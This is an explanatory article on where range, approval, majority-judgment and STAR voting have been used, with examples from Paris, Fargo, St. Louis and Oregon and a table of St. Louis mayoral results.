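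Majority judgment has had more practical effect in Paris than in the two primaries, because residents there use it to decide directly how to spend part of the city's budget. Renard writes that the city has used the method since 2021, when 65 winning projects shared €75 million.

Choosing several projects is also a different task from electing one person. Majority judgment can rank the projects, but the ranking does not reflect their cost. If the same majority likes all the projects at the top of the list, a large minority may get nothing it wants. Renard adds that, as in the primary, the city may leave out a project that most voters prefer to one of the winners.

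The think tank Terra Nova published a proposal in 2011 to use majority judgment for presidential elections. France has not adopted it.

### Few public elections use range voting

Range voting with many grades has hardly ever decided a public election. The closest examples either use only two or three grades or are internal votes held by organisations.

In Greek parliamentary elections from 1864 until the 1920s, voters could say yes or no to each candidate, which is approval voting. In Latvia, voters choose one party's list and can then mark each candidate on it with a plus, cross out the name or leave it unmarked. This amounts to evaluative voting with the grades −1, 0 and 1, but only among candidates of the same party. The United Nations Security Council uses a similar scale to gauge support for candidates for Secretary-General. Its members can "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate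 or express no opinion. But any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate, so the one with the best total may still lose.

Longer scales are more common inside organisations. The Green Party of Utah has elected officers on a scale of 0 to 9. In 2024 the Bavarian branch of Germany's Pirate Party used scores from 0 to 10 to fill the fourth and lower places on its list for the national parliament. It ordered candidates by average score and left out anyone below 5. A ranking couldn't support such a cutoff, because it puts someone last even when all the candidates are good.

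The Academy Awards have used a variant called reweighted range voting to choose the five nominees for visual effects. Members score films from 0 to 10, and a member's ballot loses weight once films that member scored highly have won a place. This gives members with other tastes more say over the remaining places.

These votes show that organisations can run a count using a long grading scale. They provide little evidence about how a large electorate would use one in a contest for political power, where voters have far more reason to exaggerate their grades.

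### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Approval voting, the two-grade form of range voting, has been used in public elections in the United States. In 2018 Fargo, North Dakota, became the first American city to adopt it, through a local ballot measure. Fargo first used it in June 2020 to elect city commissioners.

The North Dakota legislature ended Fargo's use of approval voting, which the city's voters had chosen. Governor Doug Burgum vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have banned both approval and ranked-choice voting, but his successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a similar ban in April 2025.

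St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting in November 2020, but only for the first stage of its city elections. Voters approve of as many candidates as they like in a March primary, and the top two compete in an ordinary election in April. The results for the two leading candidates for mayor were:

| | March 2021, approvals | April 2021, votes | March 2025, approvals | April 2025, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
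| Tishaura Jones | 57% | 52% | 33% | 36% |
| Cara Spencer | 46% | 48% | 68% | 64% |

The March figures for 2021 add up to more than 100% because some voters approved of both candidates. The candidate with more approvals won the April election both times, so the second stage didn't change the outcome. The second stage does make it less risky to approve of a second choice, since a voter who helps two candidates reach the final can still choose between them there.

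Missouri voters approved an amendment in November 2024 that bans ranked-choice voting. It also limits voters to one vote per position, which would rule out approval voting, but an exception protects the St. Louis system.

### STAR voting in Oregon

STAR voting, which adds a runoff to range voting, has its main base in Oregon. Mark Frohnmayer proposed it in 2014, and supporters soon tried to bring it into local elections. The public has so far turned it down each time:

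| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Lane County | Rejected, with 47.6% in favour |
| May 2024 | Eugene | Rejected |
| November 2024 | Oakridge | Rejected, with 46% in favour |

The Eugene result was a particular setback, because about 54% of the city's voters had supported the county measure in 2018. Campaigners had tried to get a city measure onto the ballot in 2020, but the council split four to four and the mayor, Lucy Vinis, cast the deciding vote against it. Under Oakridge's more cautious proposal, the town would have used STAR for three elections and then voted on whether to keep it.

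Political parties have been more willing to adopt STAR. The Democrats of Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, adopted it for their internal elections in 2019. The Independent Party of Oregon used it for its statewide primary in 2020, and the state's Democrats used it that year to elect delegates to their national convention. The Libertarian Party of Oregon authorised it for internal elections from 2023.

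*Case Studies*, a page by advocates of STAR Voting, calls the Independent Party's primary the method's first binding political use. The page also says that STAR elects "strong winners who best represent their communities", but a list of elections can't show this without an independent measure of which candidate was best. The advocates are collecting anonymous ballots for research on how people vote. The ballots should be more informative than the list, because researchers can recount them under other rules and see how many voters used only the top and bottom scores.

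According to the same page, STAR was first used to fill a public office in late 2025, when the city council of Astoria, Oregon, chose a new member for a vacant seat. The winner was sworn in at the same meeting. Only the mayor and councillors voted, and with so few ballots a tie is a real possibility. Under the rules that STAR's advocates publish, if two candidates tie for a place in the runoff, the one whom more voters prefer advances. If the runoff itself is tied, the finalist with the higher total score wins.
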